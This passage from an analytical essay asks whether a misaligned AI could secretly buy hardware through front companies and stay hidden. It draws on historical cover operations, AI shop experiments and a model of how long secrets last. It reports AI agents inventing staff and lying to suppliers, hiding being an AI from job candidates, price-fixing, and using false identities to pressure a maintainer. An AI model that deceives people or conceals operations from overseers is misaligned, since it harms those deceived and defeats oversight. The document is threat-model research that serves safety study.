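The CIA also invented a purpose for a ship that was too conspicuous to hide. A Soviet submarine had sunk in the Pacific in 1968, and the agency wanted to recover a 1,750-ton section of it from more than three miles down. In 1970, according to the CIA's *Project Azorian*, a team of engineers and contractors concluded that the only feasible method was to lower a huge claw from a ship. The billionaire Howard Hughes agreed to present the ship as his own, built to mine the sea floor. The CIA's *The Exposing of Project Azorian* treats this cover story as the answer to perhaps the hardest question the planners faced.

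Even some of the people who designed the ship believed the cover story. *Submerged* (Milgrom, 2020) describes Chuck Cannon, a naval architect who worked on the hull and had heard that Hughes wanted it for mining manganese. The crew who raised part of the submarine in the summer of 1974 had to know the ship's real purpose. Soviet crews watched the recovery from nearby vessels.

The secret came out because of an unrelated crime. That June, burglars broke into a Hughes office in Los Angeles, and the CIA feared they had taken a document about the project. To get it back, the agency had to involve the FBI and the local police, so more people learned the secret. The Los Angeles Times printed a partly wrong story in February 1975, and Seymour Hersh published a much fuller one in the New York Times on 19 March. The United States was planning a second recovery at the time. Aid's *Project Azorian*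 introduces the White House memoranda that record how President Ford and his cabinet reacted. Soviet officials were deeply embarrassed that they had not worked out the mission, according to declassified transcripts described in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

The cover had lasted about five years, partly because nobody expected to see manganese yet. A mining venture can spend years exploring before it sells anything.

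### A cipher company with secret owners

A company with real products and customers can keep going much longer. Crypto AG, a Swiss company that lasted until 2018, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned it and rigged the machines so that they could read customers' messages. The two agencies signed their agreement in Munich in 1970, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020), although Gizmodo dates an earlier deal with the CIA to 1951.

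Most of the company's employees apparently did not know who owned it. They built, sold and repaired equipment for paying customers, as they would have at any other firm. A few became suspicious, and in 1977 the company dismissed an engineer who had fixed weaknesses in machines it had sold to Syria. In 1992 Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. Bühler knew nothing about the owners, but after his release he began talking to reporters, and by the mid-1990s newspapers were writing that the machines were rigged.

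Crypto AG stayed in business for more than twenty years after that, even though suspicions about it had appeared in print. Several governments suspended or cancelled contracts, but Iran resumed buying almost at once, according to the CIA's own history. When the Washington Post and two European broadcasters revealed the whole arrangement in February 2020, Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, pointed out that people had long known about the rigging and that only the documents were new.

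The documents are a CIA history from 2004 and German recollections from 2008, and the journalists never explained how they got them. Both came from the agencies that ran the operation, so they may make it look cleverer than it was. But a Swiss parliamentary inquiry later confirmed the main story and found that Swiss intelligence had known about the operation since 1993. From then on, Switzerland also had a reason to keep it secret.

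Of these cases, Crypto AG is the closest to an AI in hidden control, because only the people giving the final instructions were hidden. It was also unusually easy to run in secret, since its owners needed to control the cipher designs but could leave almost everything else to honest managers. An AI that wanted a company to build power plants and robot factories would have to change far more of what the company did.

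### Centrifuge parts from Malaysia

SCOPE, a Malaysian company that supplied precision parts to the car and oil industries, made more than 25,000 components for a firm in Dubai, according to Fox News' *Police*. The components were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and the real buyer was Libya's secret nuclear programme. The order came through A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist whose network also sold nuclear technology to Iran and North Korea.

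Dawn reported that SCOPE admitted making the parts but said it did not know their final destination. The Malaysian police accepted this and concluded that Khan's associate B. S. A. Tahir knew the purpose and that the company had done nothing wrong, according to Malaysiakini's *Secretive Swiss consultant kept Scope in the dark*. The consultant was Urs Tinner, an engineer who worked with Tahir. According to the police report, available on Iran Watch, SCOPE's components could not make a complete centrifuge on their own. The boxes had the company's name on them, which an informed accomplice would probably have avoided.

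The police's verdict is open to doubt. The son of Malaysia's prime minister controlled SCOPE's parent company, and in 2009 the US State Department sanctioned the parent's chief executive over the affair. A metal supplier further up the chain could also have noticed a warning sign, because its June 2002 invoice included high-strength aluminium tubes of a type on nuclear control lists. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* reproduces the invoice.

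The order lasted about two years. On 4 October 2003, officials at the Italian port of Taranto removed five containers bound for Libya from a German-owned ship. CIA and MI6 officers went to the Malaysian police the following month, according to Malaysia Police (2004). The two agencies had help from Tinner, who was inside the network. Swiss prosecutors date his formal relationship with the CIA to 2003, though he may have been a reluctant source before that. He has said that he deliberately spoiled some of the parts. The Institute doubts this because in March 2002 he was insisting on good quality and his family was making a lot of money. He seems to have worked for both sides, as some French businessmen did under the occupation.

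### AI chips bought for somebody else

Recent smuggling cases involve goods a misaligned AI would want. Since October 2022, US rules have restricted exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, but Chinese buyers have obtained some through companies in other countries. By late 2026, US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations, according to a government statement quoted in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

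Courts have convicted only some of the accused. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, using paperwork that misrepresented the goods and their recipients. More than $50 million came by wire from China, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The Wire China reported that two other men charged in the same investigation, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, pleaded not guilty.

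The largest case involves a US server maker that press reports identify as Super Micro. In March 2026, prosecutors charged its co-founder Wally Liaw, its Taiwan manager Steven Chang and a broker, Willy Sun. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the indictment, which alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while claiming to be their final user. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

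Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), but prosecutors say these were dummies and the real machines had already left. When the Commerce Department arranged its own inspection that December, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another man preparing the dummies. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in autumn 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is still at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which has cut ties with all three men.

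If the allegations are true, the scheme lasted a little over two years and deceived people including Super Micro's own compliance staff, and a member of the company's board took part in the deception. Super Micro executives allegedly knew the customer very well and hid it from their colleagues to increase sales, which weakens the idea that sellers who know their large customers would stop a hidden buyer.

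Other alleged schemes were smaller. Janford Realtor, a Florida company that according to prosecutors never did any real-estate business, allegedly helped export about 400 Nvidia chips. Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs* dates that conspiracy from September 2023 to November 2025. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes an October 2026 case concerning a California reseller, Earthmade Computer, and about $300 million worth of servers.

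A seller's checks seem to have stopped at least one attempt to smuggle chips. MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* (2026) describes three people accused of seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips for China through Thailand. Nvidia told CRN (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*) that the would-be smugglers had not passed its checks and got no chips from it, though Nvidia has an interest in saying so.

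A seller can also know where its goods are going and ship them anyway. In February 2026 the Commerce Department announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for illegally shipping $126 million worth of chip-manufacturing equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. Fortune (2026) reports nearly $420 million in such penalties and forfeitures over twelve months and says such shipments continue.

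Once the chips reach China, their users have little to hide. Northwestern Polytechnical University, on a US blacklist since 2001, bought two Nvidia H200 chips in October 2026 and published the purchase on its own website, according to Reuters' *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). The smugglers only had to hide the chips in transit, because China does not enforce American export law. An AI that bought chips through intermediaries would also have to hide the building where it ran them, unless some government was willing to protect it.

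### North Korean programmers under false names

North Korea places programmers in remote jobs at American companies under stolen or invented identities and takes most of their pay, according to CBS News' *Treasury sanctions 10 North Koreans and Russians over IT worker fraud scheme*. The companies generally get some programming work in return, so they have no obvious reason to complain.

The workers depend on accomplices in the United States, who receive the laptops that employers send to new staff. Christina Chapman kept laptops at her home in Arizona, in a scheme that affected more than 300 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that she charged the North Koreans $176,850, a small sum for several years of serious crime. She and several other accomplices have been convicted. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang used at least 80 stolen identities to help place workers at more than 100 companies and brought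 in over $5 million, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold stolen identities to workers at 40 companies, was sentenced to five years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income*.

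In October 2026 prosecutors announced charges, not yet tested in court, over another scheme. It allegedly involved more than 70 companies and earned about $3 million, according to The Korea Times' *US clamps down on N. Korean IT worker schemes* (2026). The AZB's *US Justice Department Targets North Korean IT Worker Fraud Scheme* dates it from 2019 to about July 2025. If so, it lasted around six years and earned an average of less than $43,000 per company over that time. Few companies would investigate a loss that small, especially if the work got done.

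The total is much larger. CBN News' *DOJ Breaks Up North Korean Scheme that Stole Nearly $1 Billion* (2026) cites a Treasury estimate of about $800 million for 2024 alone. So a hidden organisation can earn a lot of money by selling ordinary work to many customers who each know very little. But this scheme needed a state to run it, and $800 million would pay for less than three weeks of Anthropic's contract with SpaceX.

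### How the cases compare

| Case | Who knew | Scale | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Officials and top scientists | About 130,000 workers at its peak | 3 years, but spies got in | The government's own announcement |
| Glomar Explorer | The CIA, some contractors, the crew | One ship | About 5 years | A burglary, then the press |
| Crypto AG | Intelligence agencies, a few executives | Over 120 countries as customers | About 50 years, with growing suspicion | Leaked official histories |
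| SCOPE's order | Khan's associates | Over 25,000 parts | About 2 years | Intelligence agencies and a search at a port |
| Super Micro servers (partly alleged) | Executives and brokers | $2.5 billion of servers | About 2 years | A US investigation |
| North Korean scheme of 2019–2025 (alleged) | Workers and facilitators | Over 70 companies, $3 million | About 6 years | A US investigation |

Crypto AG lasted far longer than the others. Few people knew its secret, its customers got machines that worked, and the states that knew had strong reasons to protect it. It also shipped very little. The North Korean scheme also had a state behind it and sold real work, and it moved no goods heavier than laptops. The operations that had to move controlled goods across borders, SCOPE's order and the chip schemes, lasted about two years or less.

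None of the cases involved nearly as much hardware as a large AI would need to buy in secret. The servers in the Super Micro case were worth $2.5 billion, about a twentieth of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. They would be enough to run a sizeable AI operation, but not to supply and expand one for a decade.

The Manhattan Project is the exception, since it built entire factory towns in secret. But it built them on land the US government controlled, under wartime law, with censors and military police, and it needed secrecy for only three years. An AI in hidden control of a state might have most of those advantages, but one buying through intermediaries would have none of them and would probably need to stay hidden for far longer.

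As far as the public record shows, none of the six operations ended because an ordinary supplier or worker realized what was happening and refused to continue. Informants, investigators, journalists and a burglar did more damage to them. This supports the claim that suppliers seldom know what they are serving, though accomplices would still be a risk to a hidden AI.

These cases are a poorer guide to an AI that stays inside its developer. In each one, someone at the top knew the real purpose. The executives who order chips for a misaligned AI might not know it, and then there would be no one like Fuchs or Tinner to confess.

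### The cases nobody has found

The record overrepresents failures, because operations that stay hidden never get into court files or history books. The North Korean schemes involving Chapman, the Wangs and the defendants charged in October 2026 brought in roughly $25 million in total over several years, about 3% of what the Treasury estimates the whole programme earned in 2024 alone. Even if that estimate is several times too high, prosecutors have caught only a small part of the programme. The public might never have learned who owned Crypto AG if somebody had not leaked the files.

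Failed attempts can be invisible too. When a wary seller ignores an odd enquiry, there is usually no crime to prosecute and nothing for a journalist to report. The prosecuted chip cases are mostly schemes that worked well enough to become serious, and nobody has counted how many others failed at the first enquiry. These cases therefore show that people have hidden purchases worth billions of dollars, but they aren't enough to estimate statistically how often such schemes succeed or how long they stay secret.

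## What AI systems have shown so far as buyers, managers and employers

People ran all of those hidden operations. An AI that bought through intermediaries would have to do much of the same work itself, finding suppliers, bargaining, keeping accounts and managing staff for years without a serious mistake. Since 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that sets up businesses for AI systems to run, have tested how well AI can do this work legally on a very small scale.

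### A shop in an office fridge

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout (*Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business*, 2026). Claudius lost money. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

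Claudius did better after Anthropic moved it to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), weeks with a loss became rare, and the business opened machines in New York and London. But around the same time, Anthropic also gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the models. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them.

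A second AI, which acted as chief executive, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. A misaligned AI that used copies of itself to check its purchases might have the same problem.

Staff enjoyed tricking Claudius and did so easily. An engineer proposed a contract for a large quantity of onions, to be delivered in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until somebody told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius offered that person a security job, which it had no authority to do, at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. Another employee convinced it, without any evidence, that a whole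 department had voted on a name for the chief executive, and Claudius then announced that a colleague called Mihir held the post. Throughout, a human had to approve each purchase, and people delivered the goods and stacked the shelves.

Results outside Anthropic were no better. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines run by AI agents at AI companies and similar firms. The machines had sold more than $14,000 worth of goods, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Futurism reports that in a test at the Wall Street Journal, an agent with $1,000 to spend went broke by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

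Andon Labs also caught its agents making things up. When a customer asked one agent who set its prices, it described a pricing team with a compliance officer, and it invented four names when the customer asked for them. Another agent claimed to have software that filled Amazon shopping carts, and kept describing it in detail after an Andon Labs employee accused it of lying. A front company might use a fake compliance officer in the same way, but these agents were improvising to please a customer, and anyone who asked to speak to the officer would have exposed the lie. To deceive a bank and several suppliers, an agent would have to tell them all the same story and remember it a year later.

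### A simulated year of business

Real shops are hard to compare, so Andon Labs also built a simulation, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. An AI runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, during which some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Each run starts with $500 and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed.

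Scores have risen quickly. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, ahead of Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. In July, Claude Opus 5 earned $11,182, about 40% more than Opus 4.6. But newer models didn't always do better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a decline in May, and in June Claude Fable 5 earned less than the older Opus 4.7 at every setting. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, nearly six times the Opus 5 score, but this estimate isn't based on people playing the game.

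The models also lied more purposefully than the agents of 2025, which had mostly made things up to please customers, at the shop's expense. The newer lies made money for the business. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired Snickers bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters". Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that an agent in the simulation also lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get better terms, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes Opus 5 inventing bids from rival suppliers.

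In a version called the Arena, several models compete in the same market and can email, trade with and pay one another. Opus 4.6 agreed with a rival there to fix the price of bottled water. In five later runs, only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, and GPT-5.5 never accepted one. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs' post on these runs, suggests that Fable 5 considered how easily others could detect an action as well as how much harm it did. If so, this matters more here than the price-fixing, because an AI buying in secret would also need to consider the risk of detection.

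Andon Labs had told the models to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance, and a capable model may well suspect that it is in a simulation. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often these models would lie in a real purchasing department. They do show that a model can lie to a supplier for commercial gain when its goal rewards lying. Ordinary honesty tests may not predict this, since Anthropic had said days before the Opus 5 results came out that Opus 5 behaved deceptively less often than its other recent models.

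It is less clear that cheating increased the models' earnings. Opus 4.8 lied less than earlier models and earned less, which suggests that it did. But GPT-5.5, which refused every price-fixing offer, finished ahead of Fable 5, and in a July round of the Arena GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5 by about $7,400 to $7,000. The simulation therefore doesn't clearly support or refute Barnett's claim that an AI would do better through honest trade.

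### AI managers with human staff

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to shops with employees. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco, gave an AI called Luna a corporate credit card, and told it to open a profitable shop for less than $100,000, according to SFist (2026). Luna chose the stock, commissioned a mural, advertised jobs, interviewed candidates by phone and hired two full-time workers, but failed to schedule any staff for the opening. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna also placed large, unnecessary orders. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which Andon Labs' founders thought unlikely.

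Some suppliers stopped answering, according to *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name 13 days after the shop opened. A small shop can replace a local artist who stops replying, but a buyer of lithography machines has no alternative to ASML.

Luna did not tell some job candidates it was an AI when it judged that the truth would put them off, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. This is a small, real example of the deception the argument relies on. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) adds that Luna watched its staff, made false statements about the shop and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. An AI wrote the OECD summary, so its details are less certain.

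A café in Stockholm followed in mid-April, managed by an AI called Mona, based on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised for baristas on LinkedIn and Indeed. It was much worse at running the kitchen, and ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, according to Andon Labs, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). When staff objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. The baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. The café had early sales of more than $5,700, but had spent part of its budget of just over $21,000, largely on setting up, according to UNB's *AI agent runs experimental Stockholm café as experts raise concerns*.

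People will take instructions from an AI, at least in a pleasant shop backed by a well-meaning company. Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs the San Francisco staff and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). These workers can go to a human if the AI treats them badly, and they know that their wages don't depend on its judgment. Euronews (2026) found that many customers in Stockholm come because an AI is in charge. A hidden AI could offer its staff a human employer on paper, but it would get no publicity from being an AI.

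Some websites let AI agents hire people for single errands. The best known is RentAHuman, which opened in early 2026. People list what they will do and what they charge, and an agent can book them to collect a parcel or go to a meeting. The idea attracted a lot of attention and many people signed up, but sign-ups only show that people are interested in paid work. The number of finished jobs that agents ordered without their owners telling them to would be a better measure, but it is much harder to find out. A misaligned AI would hardly need such a site, because older errand services already take orders from anyone with an account and a working payment card.

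### How well AI persuades people

A hidden buyer might also have to talk a reluctant supplier into a sale. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

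The table gives how many percentage points each group of people shifted opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how many points further the AI shifted it.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
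| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its average reply had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the AI had to write short messages at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, whether or not the claims were true, and people were very bad at telling which were false.

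These results probably transfer better to a chat with a customer than to the sale of a turbine. A supplier's lawyers can take a week to answer an email, which removes most of the AI's speed advantage, and they can ask for a bank guarantee instead of relying on what the AI tells them. The effects also faded, and a supplier that an AI had talked into a long contract would have plenty of time to reconsider. Five to ten months after the policy chats, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity chats, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

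An AI inside its developer would have to persuade the researchers who check its behaviour. They talk to it every day, often at length, so speed and the fading of persuasion over time would limit it less than they would with a supplier. But the researchers can examine it in ways a supplier can't, and they know more about the subject under discussion than most survey participants know about British policy.

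### From a café to a fab

Luna had $100,000 to spend, while a leading-edge fab costs about $20 billion and takes years to build before it sells any chips. The longest Vending-Bench run covers one simulated year. A purchasing mistake like the café's 120 eggs would cost much more in an order for chip-making equipment, and might not be discovered until the fab was half built.

Somebody also has to be legally responsible. In San Francisco, Andon Labs, a human-run company, signed the lease and employs the staff, so a landlord or worker who has a dispute with Luna can sue the company. The seller of a turbine would also want somebody to sue, so even an AI that wrote all the plans and emails would need a company to sign for it.

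The people who tested these shops were mostly trying to get cheap tungsten or free snacks, whereas a bank's compliance officer can compare a customer's answers with official records. Claudius believed in an election that never took place, but that is a different weakness from contradicting itself under questioning. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents under test had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. One refusal is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often suppliers would refuse, or how many attempts an AI would need before one agreed.

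The newer models have narrowed some of the gap. They can find ordinary goods, run a small business for longer without losing money, and do most of the steps in hiring a barista. The experiments have not tested whether an AI could manage a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars, keep one false identity consistent across many suppliers for several years, or recover after a supplier became suspicious, and good results with vending machines would not settle these questions.

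Poor results would not settle these questions either, because an AI could leave the purchasing to people who are good at it. An AI working inside the company that developed it would already have that company's buyers and lawyers, and one that bought through intermediaries could hire experienced managers for a front company. Those managers would make fewer mistakes than Luna or Mona, but they would also see the accounts and might ask questions.

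## How long concealment could last

The managers of a front company would be useful to an AI because they understood the business, but that understanding could also let them work out what was wrong with it and tell someone. How long the AI stayed hidden would depend on how many people knew enough to do this, how likely each of them was to talk, and how hard outsiders were looking.

### A simple model of a secret

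Suppose that N people know enough to expose the operation, and that each of them reveals it, on purpose or by accident, with a chance p per year. Outsiders who get no help from an insider find it at a yearly rate h. If these risks stay constant and don't affect one another, the chance S(t) that the operation is still secret after t years is

S(t) = exp(−(pN + h)t)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The sum pN + h is the exposure rate. To see where the formula comes from, cut the t years into many short periods. In each period the chance of exposure is the exposure rate times the length of the period, and the secret has to survive every one of them. Multiplying all those chances of survival together gives the exponential. The median, the time by which the secret has an even chance of having come out, is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the exposure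 rate.

With p at 1% and h at zero, only insiders can expose the secret. If ten people know, the exposure rate is 10% a year and the secret has a 37% chance of lasting ten years. If a hundred know, the median time to exposure is about eight months, and if a thousand know, it is about 25 days. If there are no insiders, but outsiders find such operations at a rate of 15% a year, the median is 4.6 years and the chance of lasting ten years is 22%.

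N includes only people who know the secret, so it would exclude most of the Manhattan Project's 130,000 workers, as well as unwitting suppliers. A supplier that notices something odd about an order counts toward h.

N also tends to grow, because people who leave still know the secret. Suppose ten employees of a front company must know the secret, and the company replaces two of them each year. After ten years, thirty people know. Together they have known it for 200 person-years, compared with 100 if no one had left, and the chance that it stays hidden for the decade falls from 37% to 14%.

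These examples use round numbers. Realistic numbers are much harder to find, because no one can measure how long a secret lasted until it comes out.

### How often people give a secret away

The best-known attempt to estimate p is in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which examines whether a conspiracy such as a faked Moon landing could have stayed secret, given how many people would have had to keep quiet. Grimes counted only leaks from insiders, so h is zero in his model. He estimated p from three real secrets that insiders had exposed: PRISM, the US National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests.

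| Secret | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Lowest yearly chance of a leak per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.025% |

Grimes made these values as low as he could, to be generous to the conspirators. He didn't know how many people were aware of PRISM, so he used the NSA's entire staff. If only 300 of them had known, the same calculation would make p a hundred times higher.

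Even with the PRISM value, secrets known to many people don't last in his model. For a secret to have a 95% chance of lasting ten years, at most 1,257 people can know it. For the same chance of lasting fifty years, the limit is 251. With the FBI value, these limits fall to about 21 and 4 people.

The paper wrongly applied a formula for a constant number of conspirators to cases where the number was falling, as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website. Grimes's graphs therefore showed the chance of exposure rising and then dropping as conspirators died, even though a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. In March, Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the equation with one that adds up the risk over time, as the example of staff turnover does. His main results did not change, because they assumed a constant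 number of people.

Martin Robbins raised a more relevant objection in nmrqip's thread, arguing that nobody can get a general value of p from three cases when one result is more than fifty times the other two. The journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, answered that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. That defence works for Grimes's purpose, since a conspiracy that fails even with very discreet members would fail with ordinary ones, but it doesn't help estimate how long a real secret would last.

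Grimes's model also limits how quickly a secret can be exposed. Its yearly rate, 1 − (1 − p)^N, can never exceed 1, so a secret needs at least three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure, however many people know it. In 2016 he calculated that a cancer cure suppressed by 714,000 drug company employees would reach that chance in a little over three years. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes 2021) uses weekly rates instead, and a plot involving 886,640 drug company employees reaches 95% in 45 weeks. The second group is only a quarter larger, so most of the difference comes from the change of units. The simpler rate pN has no such limit, but the two formulas give almost the same result when pN is small, so the choice between them hardly matters for an AI with a few dozen accomplices.

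The 1% in the first examples is about forty times the FBI value and more than two thousand times the PRISM value. But the NSA vets its staff, and most of them believe in their work. People who served a hostile AI for money would be less loyal, and the authorities might offer them immunity in exchange for talking. Their p would probably be well above the FBI value, although three cases aren't enough to estimate how far above.

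### How long cartels last

A hidden AI buyer would in some ways be more like a cartel, in which firms secretly agree on prices, than like a government secret. The firms sell real goods to customers who don't know about the agreement, and they have to keep it hidden for as long as they want the profits. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, used US Justice Department cases to estimate that a price-fixing conspiracy has at most a 13 to 17% chance of indictment in any year.

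The 13 to 17% includes both cartels that end because the authorities catch them and cartels that end because their members fall out or the market changes. How many ended each way can't be determined from data on how long cartels lasted, so the chance of discovery alone could be anything up to that figure. Harrington and Wei explain the problem in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*. Other researchers have often treated the whole figure as the chance of discovery, and Harrington and Wei admit that one of them had made the same mistake.

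Harrington and Wei estimate that a cartel has a 17% chance each year of collapsing, being discovered, or both. At that rate, about 16% of cartels would last ten years. The 224 discovered cartels in their sample had lasted 5.8 years on average. Most studies find an average of five to seven years. The economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow surveyed much of this research in 2006.

The cartel figure is a ceiling on the model's whole exposure rate, pN + h, because cartel members sometimes confess. Using 15% for h and then adding more for insiders would therefore count insiders twice. The figure may also be too high for an AI, because some causes of cartel collapse would not apply to it. Levenstein and Suslow's *Price Fixing Hits Home*, which covers more than 500 US cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, finds that cartels broke up more often when real interest rates were high, presumably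 because their members became more impatient for profit. An AI waiting for self-sufficiency would not have that reason to give up.

The same study found that a stronger amnesty policy, which lets firms that confess escape punishment, had no significant effect on how often cartels broke up, although there were signs that fewer cartels formed. This is weak evidence that offering immunity would not quickly bring an AI's accomplices forward, though the offer might still deter people from becoming accomplices.

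### How long frauds last

People who defraud their own employers get caught much sooner. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, which the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collected from its members. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third were detected within six months, and 5% lasted more than five years.

These figures offer a rough test of the model. A median of 12 months means an exposure rate of 69% a year. If that rate were the same for every fraud, 29% would be exposed in the first six months and 3% would stay hidden for more than five years. The real distribution is close to this, with somewhat more frauds in both groups.

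The model does worse on the number of people involved. It implies that each extra conspirator shortens the time a secret lasts, but the median fraud lasted 12 months whether one person, two people, or three or more took part. The larger groups also stole far more, with a median loss of $324,000 compared with $55,000 for people acting alone. One possible explanation is that accomplices remove checks as well as adding risk. If the clerk who approves invoices joins the fraud, another person could reveal it, but the clerk's review no longer protects against it. An AI that recruited a bank's compliance officer would likewise raise N and lower h.

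Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with 8 months for those by ordinary employees, presumably because few people can check what an owner does. Even with a 23-month median, a fraud would have less than a 3% chance of lasting ten years, assuming a constant detection rate.

Detection rates for employee fraud probably overstate how likely an AI that pays its bills is to be caught. An employer who is losing money has a reason to investigate, while a supplier who is paid on time has lost nothing. Suppliers do report some frauds, though. ACFE found that tips exposed 43% of the frauds it studied and that 11% of those tips came from vendors, so vendor tips exposed roughly one case in twenty.

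### The cases missing from the data

All of these durations come from cartels and frauds that somebody discovered. Harrington and Wei show that undiscovered ones don't necessarily last longer. If every cartel faces the same risks of discovery and collapse, the discovered ones are a fair sample and their average duration is correct. The average is too low if some cartels are much harder to discover, because the data contain too few of them. It can also be too high, because cartels that are much more likely to collapse on their own often disappear before anyone finds them. Harrington and Wei think the average for cartels is probably between about 15% too low and 10% too high.

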